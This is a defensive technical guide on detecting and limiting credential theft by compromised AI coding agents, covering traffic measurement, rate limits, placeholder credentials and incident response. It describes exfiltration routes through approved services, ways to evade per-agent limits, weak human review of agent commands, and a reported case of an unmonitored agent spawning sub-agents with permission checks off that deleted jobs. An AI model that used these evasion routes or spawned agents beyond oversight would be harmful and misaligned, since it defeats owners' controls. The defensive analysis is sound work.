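Much of a web request repeats earlier requests or follows from what a server has just sent. Borders and Prakash (2008), in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, used this to estimate the most information a request could be leaking, whatever its encoding or encryption. Their method predicts each request from earlier traffic and counts only the difference:

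1. It counts a fixed header, such as the browser version, only once unless it changes.
2. If the user follows a link on a page, it counts only the information in the choice. Choosing one of 16 links conveys log₂(16) = 4 bits, however long the address is.
3. For a form, it ignores the field names and default values that the server supplied and counts what the user entered.
4. For requests from other programs, it counts the edits needed to turn a recent request to the same server into the new one.

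In the running example, the request that opens an issue is 285 bytes long. If the agent had just opened a similar issue, most of the headers would be the same, so the proxy would count little more than the new 25-character title. If the body also contained a stolen copy of the 40-byte token, that copy would be larger than everything else the proxy counted, but it would add only about 14% to the request's raw size.

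The proxy should treat text as repeated only if the agent has already sent it to the same destination, in the same part of a request. The token appears in the `Authorization` header of every request, so a method that ignored all repeated text would also ignore a stolen copy elsewhere in a request. Text that the agent has already sent to its model provider is still new to the code host.

Borders and Prakash tested the method on six half-hour browsing sessions. It reduced the measured volume to between 0.3% and 6.0% of the raw bytes. A session on a blog fell from 108,565 bytes to 351, and one on a web mail site from 619,661 to 37,218. Most of the remaining overestimate came from web page scripts that built addresses the method couldn't predict. Overestimating can cause false alarms but doesn't hide leaks.

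The researchers published a follow-up the next year, *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009). A patent application, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (Borders, 2009), appears to describe the same work. The newer system ran the scripts on each page to predict more requests. It also counted at least 6 bits per request for information that could be hidden in the request's timing; the 2008 version had not counted timing.

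Borders reports results for 507,505 requests from ten people's ordinary browsing over 30 days. The measured volume averaged 1.48% of the raw bytes, compared with 9.87% for ordinary compression. This reduced the average request from 980 bytes to 15.8, or about 27 KB per person per day. In a graph of one working day, a 100 KB leak was barely noticeable in the raw traffic but stood out clearly in the measured volume. However, a 1.7 KB key would be only about 6% of a person's average daily total, and the measurements varied widely from one request to another.

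This precision took a lot of computing. On a laptop, the prototype handled requests at about 0.25 megabits per second and used 120 MB of memory to process 20 MB of traffic. Modern hardware would help, but a proxy serving many agents would probably need a simpler method.

### How agents' traffic differs

Agents send far more than the people in those studies did, mainly because they resend the conversation with each model call.

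Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, measured this in their own use of Claude Code and Codex. They collected 357,161 model calls from 43 people over about eight months. The median call contained about 119,000 tokens of repeated history and 875 newly processed tokens, and the model replied with 214. (A token here is a piece of text, often a few characters long, not a credential.)

At a little over three bytes per token, such a call would be about 400 KB, although formatting and compression also affect its size on the network. An agent that made 200 of these calls in a day would send 80 MB. A stolen 40-byte API credential would be one part in two million of that, so no threshold on the daily total could detect it.

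Few studies have directly measured agents' network traffic. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) analysed tests of a personal-assistant agent under ten simulated network conditions. Instructions averaged only 144 bytes, but for each one the agent sent an average of about 176 KB over the internet and received about 354 KB. Most of what it sent was the accumulated conversation, standing instructions and tool descriptions in its model calls.

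This agent sent about half as much as it received, but the ratio depends heavily on the task. Bouazizi reports that image-generation services sent less than a ten-thousandth of what they received, while a video-analysis service sent at least 300 times as much as it received. A coding agent's model calls are probably closer to video analysis, since they contain hundreds of input tokens for every output token. An owner monitoring this ratio therefore needs a separate baseline for each kind of work.

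*MINT* (2026) provides traces of generative AI traffic from three providers, and *ANT* (2026) provides a dataset of agent traffic, which other researchers can use to study traffic patterns. The most important information for a volume baseline is how much one agent's daily total varies, but published figures for this seem to be lacking. Zhu and colleagues released the times and token counts of their calls under pseudonyms, so other researchers could estimate this variation for the 43 users.

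Their figures suggest that the variation is large. The median session had 15 model calls that followed a tool's output, while the busiest 1% had at least 1,107. At 400 KB per call, the median session would send 6 MB in those calls, and the busiest 1% would each send at least 440 MB. The agent in the example would exceed its 104 MB threshold after about 260 calls, so one long but legitimate job could set off the alert. Measuring bytes per call would help, because a long job would then look much like a short one.

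Because each model call repeats the earlier conversation, a decrypting proxy could compare it with the previous call in the same session and count only the new text. In the trace, calls that extended the conversation added about 1,800 tokens on average, or roughly 6 KB. At that rate, the proxy would count about 1.2 MB over 200 calls instead of 80 MB. It could also subtract the model's replies, which have already passed through it.

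This would make a stolen file much easier to notice, and it needs far less computing than the browser method. A 40-byte token would still be only one part in 30,000 of the count. The count would also jump when an agent replaced its history with a summary, unless the proxy recognised the summary as the model's own text. Such replacements happened in 9.7% of the sessions.

Some of Web Tap's other signals would be less useful for agents, because they were meant to distinguish programs' traffic from people's, and an agent is a program that may run all night. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (2026) observes that agents' tool calls can resemble the regular messages that malware sends to its operator, because they come in periodic bursts at machine speed. Filters based on timing or request format would therefore need to learn what each agent normally does.

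A new agent has no history, so the owner can start with a baseline from agents that do similar work and rely more on the agent's own record as it grows. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a similar fallback for databases. When the system can't rely on a user's record for a particular table and hour, it uses the user's other hours, then the user's other tables, then other people who read the same table. Many agents exist for only one task, so the owner should keep their history by role rather than by individual agent. Switching off alerts while a new agent establishes its baseline would be risky, since an attacker could compromise the agent on its first day and make the theft part of the baseline.

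### Theft through an approved service

The transfer in Darktrace's laboratory test, introduced in the first section, is hard to detect by monitoring destinations. The 1 GB file left through the model provider's own file-storage service, at the same address as the agent's ordinary model calls, so a list of new hosts would not have revealed the transfer.

But 1 GB is about 17 times a median day's traffic for the agent in our example, so even the crude 104 MB threshold would have caught it. The ratio of sent to received data would probably have changed sharply too. If the proxy decrypted the traffic, it could also keep separate baselines for model calls and file uploads. An agent that had never used the file service would then set off an alert with its first upload, whatever the size. If the agent doesn't need that service, the owner could block the service's path.

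Darktrace recommends comparing the agent's processes and network traffic with a baseline. According to Help Net Security, the warning signs are commands with odd arguments and an unusual ratio of data sent to the provider to data received from it. Considering the two kinds of evidence together seems sensible, because a large upload is less suspicious if the agent has just received a task that requires one.

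*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a similar link between processes and connections. One of its rules flags a program that looks up a model provider's address and then starts a command shell. The rule helps an organisation find agents it didn't know about, but it can't identify a compromised one because every coding agent behaves this way. Monitoring on the computer itself also can't detect agents that run inside virtual machines or containers, or entirely in the cloud. In those cases, the owner has to collect the process records inside the agent's own environment.

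Darktrace sells security monitoring, so it benefits if customers think approved destinations are unsafe. *AI Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), a post on the company's blog, argues that organisations need to understand how agents behave after approving them. Help Net Security gives no detection rate or false positive rate for the recommended method, and Darktrace hasn't seen the technique used in real attacks. The test still shows that the route works on one platform. Darktrace hasn't reproduced it on others, although its chief AI officer, Tim Bazalgette, says OpenAI has an equivalent upload service.

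According to Bazalgette, exposure depends on whether a provider offers storage alongside its models, how much each credential permits, and whether customers can see what the agent writes to that storage. The last affects volume monitoring because an owner who gets a record of uploads from the provider can measure them even when the proxy can't decrypt the traffic.

If the attacker had uploaded only the 1.7 KB private key, the agent's total for the day would have risen by about 0.003%. To detect the theft, the owner would have had to notice the first use of the file service or the unusual process that made the upload.

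## Rate limits and what they can slow

Volume monitoring can show that an agent is sending too much data, but the data keeps leaving until someone acts on the alert. A rate limit works without human action because the proxy applies it to every request. It slows large thefts but has almost no effect on small ones.

### How a token bucket works

Most rate limiters use a design called a token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits to send data and have nothing to do with credentials. Suppose the owner sets a burst of 100 KB and a rate of 10 KB a minute, with one permit per byte:

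1. The bucket starts full, with 100,000 permits.
2. The proxy adds 10,000 permits a minute. Once the bucket is full, it discards any extra ones.
3. When the agent sends a request, the proxy checks that the bucket holds one permit for each byte. If it does, the proxy removes those permits and forwards the request.
4. If there are too few permits, the proxy leaves the bucket as it is and delays or refuses the request.

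The 285-byte request in the running example would leave 99,715 permits. The agent could send 350 such requests at once and then about 35 a minute.

If the proxy's bucket holds at most b permits (the burst), refills at a rate of at most r, and loses one permit for every byte sent, at most b + rt bytes can leave in time t. Encoding, encrypting or splitting the data doesn't change this limit, which is the main advantage of a rate limit over searching requests for credentials. Like simple volume monitoring, a rate limit also works without decryption, as long as the proxy counts whole requests and not just their bodies.

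### One limit, four thefts

This is how long four thefts would take under that limit:

| What the attacker takes | Size | Shortest time to send it |
|---|---|---|
| One API token | 40 bytes | Leaves at once |
| 23,800 such tokens | 952 KB | 85 minutes |
| A large file | 1 GB | 69 days |
| A very large data set | 1 TB | 190 years |

The number 23,800 comes from a real server, described in the next section. In that case, the burst lets the first 2,500 tokens out immediately, and the remaining 852 KB takes 85 minutes at 10 KB a minute. The burst makes almost no difference for the two largest thefts. Real thefts would take somewhat longer, because request headers and the agent's normal work also use up permits.

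A byte limit therefore protects bulk data but not a secret smaller than the traffic the agent needs to send, such as a single key. To hold back the 40-byte token, the owner would have to set the burst limit below 40 bytes, which would also block the harmless 285-byte request.

### What to count

Many limiters count requests instead of bytes. If a limiter allows 60 requests a minute and each can carry 1 MB, the agent can send 60 MB a minute, which is 6,000 times the rate in the example.

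The documentation for Oktsec's proxy, introduced earlier, shows how this works in a current product. The owner sets a number of requests per agent and a window, which is 60 seconds in the examples. The documentation also sets a maximum body size of 1 MB. Together, these settings would allow:

| Requests per minute | Most data per minute | Time to send 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 MB | 20 minutes |
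| 100 | 100 MB | 10 minutes |
| 200 | 200 MB | 5 minutes |

The numbers appear to be illustrations rather than recommendations, since a "researcher" agent gets 100 requests in one example and 200 in another. The true amounts could also be higher, because Oktsec's *Use Case* describes the 1 MB setting as the largest body the proxy scans. If larger bodies pass unscanned, the request limit doesn't cap the number of bytes sent. An owner should test whether they do before relying on the limit.

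Fixed windows can also let through more traffic than a token bucket would. An agent can use one minute's allowance just before the minute ends and the next minute's just after, producing a short burst of up to twice the limit.

Request limits are still useful against a theft that needs thousands of small requests, and against an agent stuck in a loop. They do little against a credential split across four requests, as in the *Silent Egress* experiment, because four requests fit easily within any of these limits.

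A limit on distinct destinations caps how many hosts, or how many repositories on one host, an agent can contact in a day. It matters most when each destination has its own byte limit, because those limits add up. An agent allowed to send 10 KB a minute to each of 20 hosts can send 200 KB a minute in total. A strict allowlist already caps the number of hosts, but it may still let the agent write to any number of repositories or accounts on them. A destination limit doesn't slow data going to a single destination.

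If the credentials are in a store that releases them one at a time, the owner can also limit how often the agent reads them. This limit applies before a credential can be put in a request, and it counts a 40-byte token the same as a 1.7 KB private key. If an agent could read five credentials immediately and then five more each hour, reading 23,800 would take about 198 days, compared with 85 minutes to send them under the byte limit. An agent that normally needs three credentials would rarely reach the read limit.

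A read limit fails if one file contains all the credentials or if they are already in the agent's context window. It also can't protect the credentials the agent is supposed to read. The agent in the running example needs only a few credentials, so a read limit mainly stops an attacker from using the agent to collect others.

### Why bandwidth limits suit model weights better

AI developers use the same kind of control to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The company called this control more experimental than the others it highlighted. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of the system would find it very difficult to get the weights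 out before someone noticed.

Anthropic also reported that setting the limits improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. Owners of agents would probably benefit in the same way, since a limit that breaks legitimate work reveals traffic they didn't know about.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that bandwidth limits make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the company still lists bandwidth limits among ten main controls but redacts its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Neither account gives the actual limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

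Because the weights are so large, the limit can be generous. At 10 MB a minute, which is 1,000 times the rate in the example, 1 TB would still take 69 days to send. Either limit would let the 40-byte token through immediately.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states. It proposes keeping the most sensitive models in isolated networks, with hardware that caps the outgoing data rate. The cap should be low enough to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody detects the attempt. Larger legitimate transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

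The draft states that this plan depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it requires other controls if that isn't true. The assumption clearly fails for credentials, because a token is smaller than almost any request an agent makes.

Weights also differ from credentials in how much a partial theft is worth. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is far less valuable than all of it, so a defender who interrupts the transfer has prevented most of the harm. Each of the 23,800 tokens, by contrast, works by itself. If the owner stopped the transfer after an hour, the attacker could already have 17,500 of them.

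*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends requiring every outgoing message from a server that runs a model to match an incoming one. The operator can require this because the server only has to answer requests. The rule is hard to apply to an agent, which starts its own requests, and an unexpected request may be part of its job. The paper's advice to enforce fixed formats is easier to adapt. If requests to a package registry only need to name a package and a version, the proxy can refuse anything longer.

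### How much can leave before someone stops it

A rate limit only slows a theft, so the total loss depends on how long the theft continues. The most that can leave before the owner stops it is:

maximum loss = b + r × (time to detect + time to respond)

Response time runs from detection until the agent can no longer send anything. If detection takes 30 minutes and response takes 15, the example limit caps the loss at 100 + 10 × 45 = 550 KB.

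The table shows how the maximum loss grows under the example limit and under a limit with the same burst but a tenth of the rate.

| Time from start of theft to stop | Loss at 10 KB a minute | Loss at 1 KB a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 200 KB | 110 KB |
| 1 hour | 700 KB | 160 KB |
| 1 day | 14.5 MB | 1.5 MB |
| 1 week | 101 MB | 10 MB |
| Never stopped | Everything | Everything |

If the owner reacts within ten minutes, much of the loss comes from the burst, so cutting the rate to a tenth reduces the loss by less than half. Reducing the burst would help more. The rate determines almost all of the loss if the owner takes days to react.

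Detection often takes much longer than the response. According to ai.rud.is, in April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They had access to an advanced model for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Under the example limit, an agent leaking data on the same timetable could have sent about 202 MB before detection and only 0.9 MB during the response, so a faster response would have prevented very little of the leak.

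Oktsec's checklist advises owners to review the proxy's logs weekly and to set up automatic notifications for blocked requests. The notifications matter more, because a theft that only shows up in a weekly review could last seven days and take up to 101 MB, enough for about 2.5 million tokens.

Owners rarely know in advance how long detection will take. Brown and colleagues use a simple model that treats it as a matter of chance. If the defender has a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, and the theft takes T days, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)ᵀ. They apply this to model weights, which an attacker can compress to shorten the theft, but the formula works for any data. With the example limit, it gives:

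| Daily chance of detection | 23,800 tokens, 10 KB a minute | 1 GB, 10 KB a minute | 1 GB, 5 KB a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | More than 99.9% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |

Halving the rate limit doubles the time needed to steal 1 GB, from 69 to 139 days. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, the thief's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. Stealing the tokens takes only 85 minutes, so even a 5% daily chance of detection barely reduces the thief's chance of success.

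The model probably overstates the benefit of a tighter limit because it assumes that a slow theft is as noticeable each day as a fast one. The volume tests in the last section are worse at detecting small daily rises, so a tighter limit could lower p while raising T.

When nobody is watching, p is zero and the extra time doesn't help. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that were also unmonitored and had permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. They might not have noticed a stolen credential, since copying one leaves the original in place.

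A rate limiter can also provide some detection, because an agent that keeps reaching a well-chosen limit is doing something unusual. But the owner has to set limits that normal work rarely reaches and send the alerts to someone who will read them. When METR's key was stolen, its staff were already used to spurious rate-limit errors.

### Different limits for different destinations

No coding agent could work with a total limit of 10 KB a minute. At the figures in the last section, a typical model call is about 400 KB, so it would need 40 minutes' worth of permits. With a burst of 100 KB, the bucket could never hold that many. The burst has to be at least as large as the largest request the owner wants to allow, and an attacker can use the same burst.

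Separate limits for each destination avoid applying the model provider's needs to everything else. For the agent in the running example, with invented figures, they might be:

| Destination | Median day | Burst | Rate per minute | Most in one hour | Time to send 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 58 MB | 4 MB | 4 MB | 244 MB | 4 hours |
| Code host | 2 MB | 500 KB | 10 KB | 1.1 MB | 69 days |
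| Package registry | 50 KB | 20 KB | 0.2 KB | 32 KB | 9.5 years |

All the rates are well above the daily averages because agents work in bursts. The model provider's limit allows about ten typical calls a minute, which a busy agent might need, but it gives little protection because Darktrace's 1 GB file could get out in about four hours.

A decrypting proxy can set tighter limits by giving file uploads their own bucket, or by counting only the new text in each model call. The new text averages about 6 KB, so ten calls a minute would need 60 KB a minute. Sending 1 GB at that rate would take more than 11 days. The burst allowance would have to be larger, since all the text in a session's first call is new.

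Researchers have proposed similar limits to slow the theft of model weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that strict limits can harm legitimate users, but that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do. A defender who compresses the text before it leaves can therefore set a lower limit without reducing what users receive.

At the code host, the rate limit works well with the volume monitor. An agent sending as fast as the limit allows would reach the 4.2 MB daily alert threshold from the last section in about six hours. If the monitor keeps a running total and the owner stops the agent within another hour, the loss is at most 4.8 MB. Without the limit, a fast connection could send far more than that in the final hour alone. A slower theft might never trigger the alert, even with the rate limit.

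Even these limits will sometimes block legitimate work. A push to the code host that includes a 3 MB image would exceed the 500 KB burst. The proxy could forward the body gradually as permits arrive, but that would take more than four hours. Raising the burst to 3 MB would allow the push but would also let an attacker take six times as much at once. A temporary exception for that one push seems better.

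### Limits across many agents

Limits on individual agents add up. If a company runs 700 agents and allows each one 10 KB a minute, together they can send 7 MB a minute, after an initial burst of 70 MB. An attacker who controlled all of them could send 1 GB in about two and a quarter hours, instead of the 69 days it would take with one agent. The attacker could also send the 23,800 tokens at once, because each agent would need to send only 34. An attacker could gain this control through a malicious package that many agents install.

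The company can add a shared bucket for the whole fleet, so that each request needs permits from both the agent's bucket and the shared one. Most agents are idle or sending little at any moment, so the shared rate can be far below the sum of the agents' individual rates. If the 700 agents normally send a combined 1 MB a minute to the code host, and the shared rate is 1.5 MB a minute, sending 1 GB would take at least 11 hours, ignoring the burst.

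A shared bucket also lets one agent use up the permits and make the rest wait, so the company still needs a limit for each agent. If the fleet uses several proxies, they need a common count. Otherwise each proxy enforces the limit separately, and ten proxies together allow ten times as much.

A new agent identity normally starts with a full bucket. If a compromised agent can start other agents, each with its own 100 KB burst, starting one a minute adds 100 KB a minute, ten times the original rate. Forbidding agents from starting others would disrupt legitimate work, because many use helpers for parts of a task, as the one on Anthropic's cluster did. Instead, helpers can draw on the bucket of the agent that started them. The owner can also start new buckets empty, which would delay a full burst by ten minutes in this example, and keep the counts when an agent restarts.

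Per-agent rate limits work only if the proxy can tell which agent sent a request. An agent behind Oktsec's proxy could avoid its own limit by leaving out the header that names it, so the owner should make the global limit at least as strict as the per-agent limits.

### Delaying, refusing or asking for approval

When a request exceeds the limit, the proxy can delay it, refuse it, or ask a person to approve it.

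Delaying requests works well when an agent is slightly over the limit. If the agent is 20 KB over the example limit, the proxy holds the request for two minutes, and then the agent continues its work. Longer delays cause trouble because many programs give up after a minute or so and try again, which adds more requests to the queue. A delay can also hide a theft, because the data still leaves and nothing visibly fails. The proxy should therefore raise an alert when it repeatedly delays an agent's requests.

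Refusing a request gives a clearer signal than delaying it. The standard HTTP response for exceeding a rate limit is 429, which can include how long the client should wait. Oktsec's proxy returns 403 when it blocks a destination or finds a credential, and logs the block. Refusal is better for requests far above the limit, since delaying them only postpones the loss. But an agent may respond to a refusal by splitting a legitimate upload into smaller parts, which looks much like an attempt to get around the limit.

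Approval lets the owner keep limits low and still allow the occasional large upload. But it takes someone's time, and people become careless if they have to approve too much. In a February 2026 report on sabotage risks from its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that its staff's reviews of agents' commands appear weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thinks this is probably because nearly all the commands people review are harmless. Most of its users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

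The same report illustrates how little a person can check. An automated supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week in the company's internal use of Claude Code. Software filtered and summarised them, and a researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. If 700 agents each asked for approval twice a day, they would generate 9,800 requests a week, about as many as the supervisor flagged.

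The proxy should therefore rarely ask a person for approval. It can delay small excesses, refuse large ones by default, and ask only when the owner has said that a type of upload, such as publishing a release, may be legitimate. The request should show the destination, the size of the upload, and how much the agent normally sends there. If the person agrees, the proxy should allow that one transfer and leave the limit unchanged, because a permanent increase would also let an attacker send more data.

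## Limiting the harm of a missed leak

If a compromised agent encrypts its 40-byte code-host token and posts the result in a public issue, the theft can get past all three controls, so the owner also needs to make stolen credentials less useful.

### Giving the agent a stand-in credential

A stand-in credential is a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real credential in outbound requests. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes this setup for Hermes, an agent that can run its commands inside a Docker container. The open-source iron-proxy runs outside the container and has the real keys. The container has only placeholders, stored under the names programs normally use to look up keys, so the programs work unchanged.

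When a program in the container calls a model provider, the steps are:

1. The program puts the placeholder in the `Authorization` header and sends the request through the proxy.
2. The proxy checks whether the destination is on the allowlist. If it isn't, the proxy refuses the request and logs the attempt.
3. The proxy decrypts the request by TLS interception and finds the placeholder in the header.
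4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key, encrypts the request again and forwards it to the provider.

An attacker who gets the agent to reveal the keys in its container receives only placeholders, which the providers don't accept. Encoding, splitting or encrypting the placeholders makes no difference. A placeholder still works through iron-proxy, but the proxy listens only on an address inside the machine, so nobody elsewhere on the network can connect to it.

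The proxy must limit where in a request it replaces the placeholder with the real token. If it replaced the placeholder everywhere, a compromised agent could write the placeholder in a public issue and the proxy would publish the real token. iron-proxy replaces placeholders only in authentication headers and, for one Google service, in a query parameter. A proxy should also tie each placeholder to the host it is meant for, so the agent can't have the real code-host token sent to the package registry.

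The helper containers in Maiti's healthcare deployment do the same job without interception. But the owner must configure each program with the helper's address, which is probably easier for a few known services than for all the tools a coding agent might run.

Stand-ins don't work for every credential. To use Amazon's cloud, for example, a program computes a signature from its secret key, so replacing text in a header doesn't help. iron-proxy leaves these credentials in the container and only warns the owner. The 1.7 KB private key in the running example has the same problem, because the agent's programs use it to sign messages. The owner could move that key to a separate signing service, which would receive a message and return only the signature.

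iron-proxy is off by default. Once the owner turns it on, Hermes won't start a container unless the proxy is running. The owner can disable this check, but Hermes may then start a container with the real keys inside.

### Why alerts become more precise

Without stand-ins, the proxy has to permit the real token in one header at one host and block it everywhere else. Stand-ins simplify this check because the agent should never send the real token, so finding it in a request to any host means something has gone wrong. The proxy has to check before it inserts the real token, since every authenticated request contains it afterwards.

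In the earlier example of a company whose agents send a million requests a day, three of the ten daily alerts from exact comparison were false because of outdated destination rules. With stand-ins, a request to a provider's new host would contain only the stand-in. The request would fail, and someone would have to update the rules, but it wouldn't look like a leak.

Real leaks should also become rarer, because the agents hold fewer real credentials. If the proxy detected two real leaks a day instead of seven, and those were the only alerts, precision would rise from 70% to 100%. These figures are invented, and Nous Research reports no measurements of the effect. Some alerts would still involve no attacker. For example, an agent might send an old settings file to the model provider, but the owner would want to know that the file contains a working token.

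Placeholders can also help reveal theft. The proxy can raise an alert when one appears in a request body or in a request to the wrong host. If the owner uses a real token with no permissions as the placeholder, it also serves as a decoy, and the code host can record any attempt to use it. iron-proxy generates its own placeholders, which a provider would reject as unknown.

### What stand-ins leave open

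A compromised agent can still misuse its access through the proxy, which adds the real credential to each request. The agent could delete a repository, read private code or run up a bill with the model provider. Rules restricting HTTP methods and URL paths can block some of this. The misuse ends when the owner stops the agent, whereas a copied key would keep working.

Stand-ins protect only the credentials the owner has replaced. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in settings files for MCP tools on public GitHub, and confirmed that 2,117 (9%) were valid. Similar files are often stored on the machines where agents run. Nous Research warns that iron-proxy doesn't inspect files that the owner makes available to the container.

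Code repositories are a particular problem because Git keeps old versions of every file. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a sponsored article by GitGuardian, describes a test with ARTEX, an open-source framework of agents for security testing. The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository. Whenever the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that the next commit had deleted. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment.

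The model declined to use the credentials it found. An agent built for security testing is also more likely to look for secrets than an ordinary coding agent. But an attacker who steers a coding agent can tell it to look, and the agent already has the tools to do so. Owners should therefore scan a repository's full history before giving it to an agent, and revoke any working credentials they find.

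A service may also return a credential in its reply. A program that logs in often receives a session token, and a code host may display a newly created key. A proxy that changes only requests would let these into the container. It could also search replies and substitute new placeholders, but it would have to recognise credentials it had never seen. Blocking the requests that create or display credentials is simpler, if the agent doesn't need to make those requests.

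The proxy holds all the real credentials, which makes it an attractive target. According to Nous Research, another program running under the same user account could read the keys from iron-proxy's memory. The placeholders are also no longer reliable protection if someone steals the private key of the proxy's certificate authority or redirects the agent's traffic to a different proxy. The main Hermes program runs outside the container and uses real keys for its own model calls, so an attacker who compromises that program can take those keys.

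The theft at METR shows why the proxy should be on a separate machine. If the agent had held only a placeholder, revealing it would not have helped the attacker. But the attacker also added a login key to the server to keep access. If the proxy had been running on that server, the attacker might have been able to take the real key.

### Short lifetimes

If a credential expires, the thief has less time to use it. Suppose that the agent always has one valid token, that a thief copies it at a random moment, and that the thief can't get the next one. The chance that the copy still works when the thief tries it is:

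| Lifetime of each token | Tried after 5 minutes | After 2 hours | After 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 99.7% | 92% | 0% |
| 90 days | More than 99.9% | 99.9% | 77% |
| No expiry | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GitGuardian's lowest estimate of the time from theft to use is two hours. A one-hour token would always have expired by then, but it would give little protection against a thief who acted within five minutes. Many credentials have no expiry date and stay valid for years. More than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

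Programs usually need a longer-lived credential to obtain each short-lived token. If that credential is in the agent's container, a thief can take it instead of the token, so the proxy should hold it. Even then, an agent that remains compromised can send out each new short-lived token it receives.

A thief can also use a short-lived credential to create lasting access. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder who took over user accounts at an organisation and then tried to add new credentials to one of its application identities, which programs use to log in. The new credentials would have kept working after the organisation recovered the accounts. The attempt failed because the intruder lacked permission to add them.

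### Narrow scope

A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits. The agent in the running example only needs to open issues and upload code in `acme/shop`, so its token doesn't need permission to access other repositories, delete anything or create new tokens.

Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* describes the damage that stolen credentials with broad permissions can cause. A group called JadePuffer obtained the credentials of two application identities in an organisation's Azure cloud. In about seven minutes, it made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, and most of the accounts were deleted. It also attacked the backups. The group could delete these resources because the identities had permission to do so. Microsoft, which investigated, attributes the attack to AI agents.

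A spending limit is a useful way to restrict a model-provider key. A cap of $1,000 a day would have limited the theft from METR to about $21,000 of credits over three weeks, instead of about $600,000. METR could not set a limit on that kind of key at the time, and it has since added spending alerts where it can. An alert is weaker than a cap because someone has to respond to it. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* describes a case from the security research team Unit 42 in which a stolen key led to nearly $1 million in charges before the victim contained it.

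Even a narrowly scoped token has to allow what the agent's job requires. If the agent has to read private source code, anyone who steals its token can read that code too. Owners may also find it hard to predict which permissions an agent needs. The proxy's log can help, because it shows which ones the agent has used.

### Binding a credential to a client or network

Binding adds a condition that the thief should find hard to meet, so that a copy of the credential is no longer enough.

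A service can bind a token to a client by requiring the client to sign each request with a private key, then checking the signature against the public key it has on record for that token. A thief with only the token can't produce the signature. But if the private key is a file in the agent's container, the thief can copy that too. Keeping the key in a hardware chip or a separate signing service prevents copying, although a compromised agent could still request signatures while it is running. Many services don't support this kind of token.

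A service can instead accept a token only from certain network addresses. The owner in the running example could tell the code host to accept the token only from the proxy's address. An attempt to use it from elsewhere would then fail and show the owner that the token had leaked. An attacker could still send requests through the compromised agent or from another machine behind the same address. The owner also has to update the list whenever the proxy's address changes, or legitimate requests will fail.

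### After an alert

Suppose the code host reports that someone has tried to use the agent's decoy credential. The proxy detected no leak, so the owner doesn't know when the theft happened or what else the thief took.

The owner should stop the agent first. Blocking it at the proxy is the fastest way, and pausing its machine without deleting it preserves the evidence. METR stopped the compromised server, copied its contents for investigation and withdrew all the researcher's access. Stopping the agent ends any misuse through the proxy, but a credential the thief has already copied still works.

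Next, the owner revokes and replaces every credential the agent could reach. Deleting the public copy of a leaked credential isn't enough. An employee of JadePuffer's victim had posted the credentials for one of the two identities in a public GitHub issue. Someone later edited the issue, but the secret remained in its edit history. Microsoft couldn't tell whether the attackers got it from there.

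TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* describes another incomplete clean-up. In May 2026, attackers used secrets stolen from Microsoft's automated build system to publish malicious packages. The packages were soon removed, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and the same attackers seem to have used them again to compromise 73 repositories. After revoking a credential, the owner should confirm that the service now rejects it, because it is easy to revoke the wrong one, as Cline did in the incident described in the first section.

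Revoking a credential can break other programs that use it. GitGuardian advises identifying those programs before replacing the credential. That is sensible for an old leak with no sign of misuse, but during a theft, a short outage will usually do less harm than a delay. Stand-ins make replacement easier because only the proxy needs the new credential. In one Hermes configuration, the owner changes the key in a password manager and restarts the proxy.

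The owner then checks the issuer's log to see whether anyone used the credential. According to Microsoft's documentation, log entries for Azure Key Vault, a service that stores secrets, record the caller's network address and identity, the operation and the secret requested. If all the agent's legitimate requests pass through the proxy, a request that appears in the issuer's log but not in the proxy's probably came from the thief. The search should start from the earliest time the credential could have leaked, which may be long before the alert. It should also cover new keys, accounts and permissions, because these may still work after the owner revokes the original credential.

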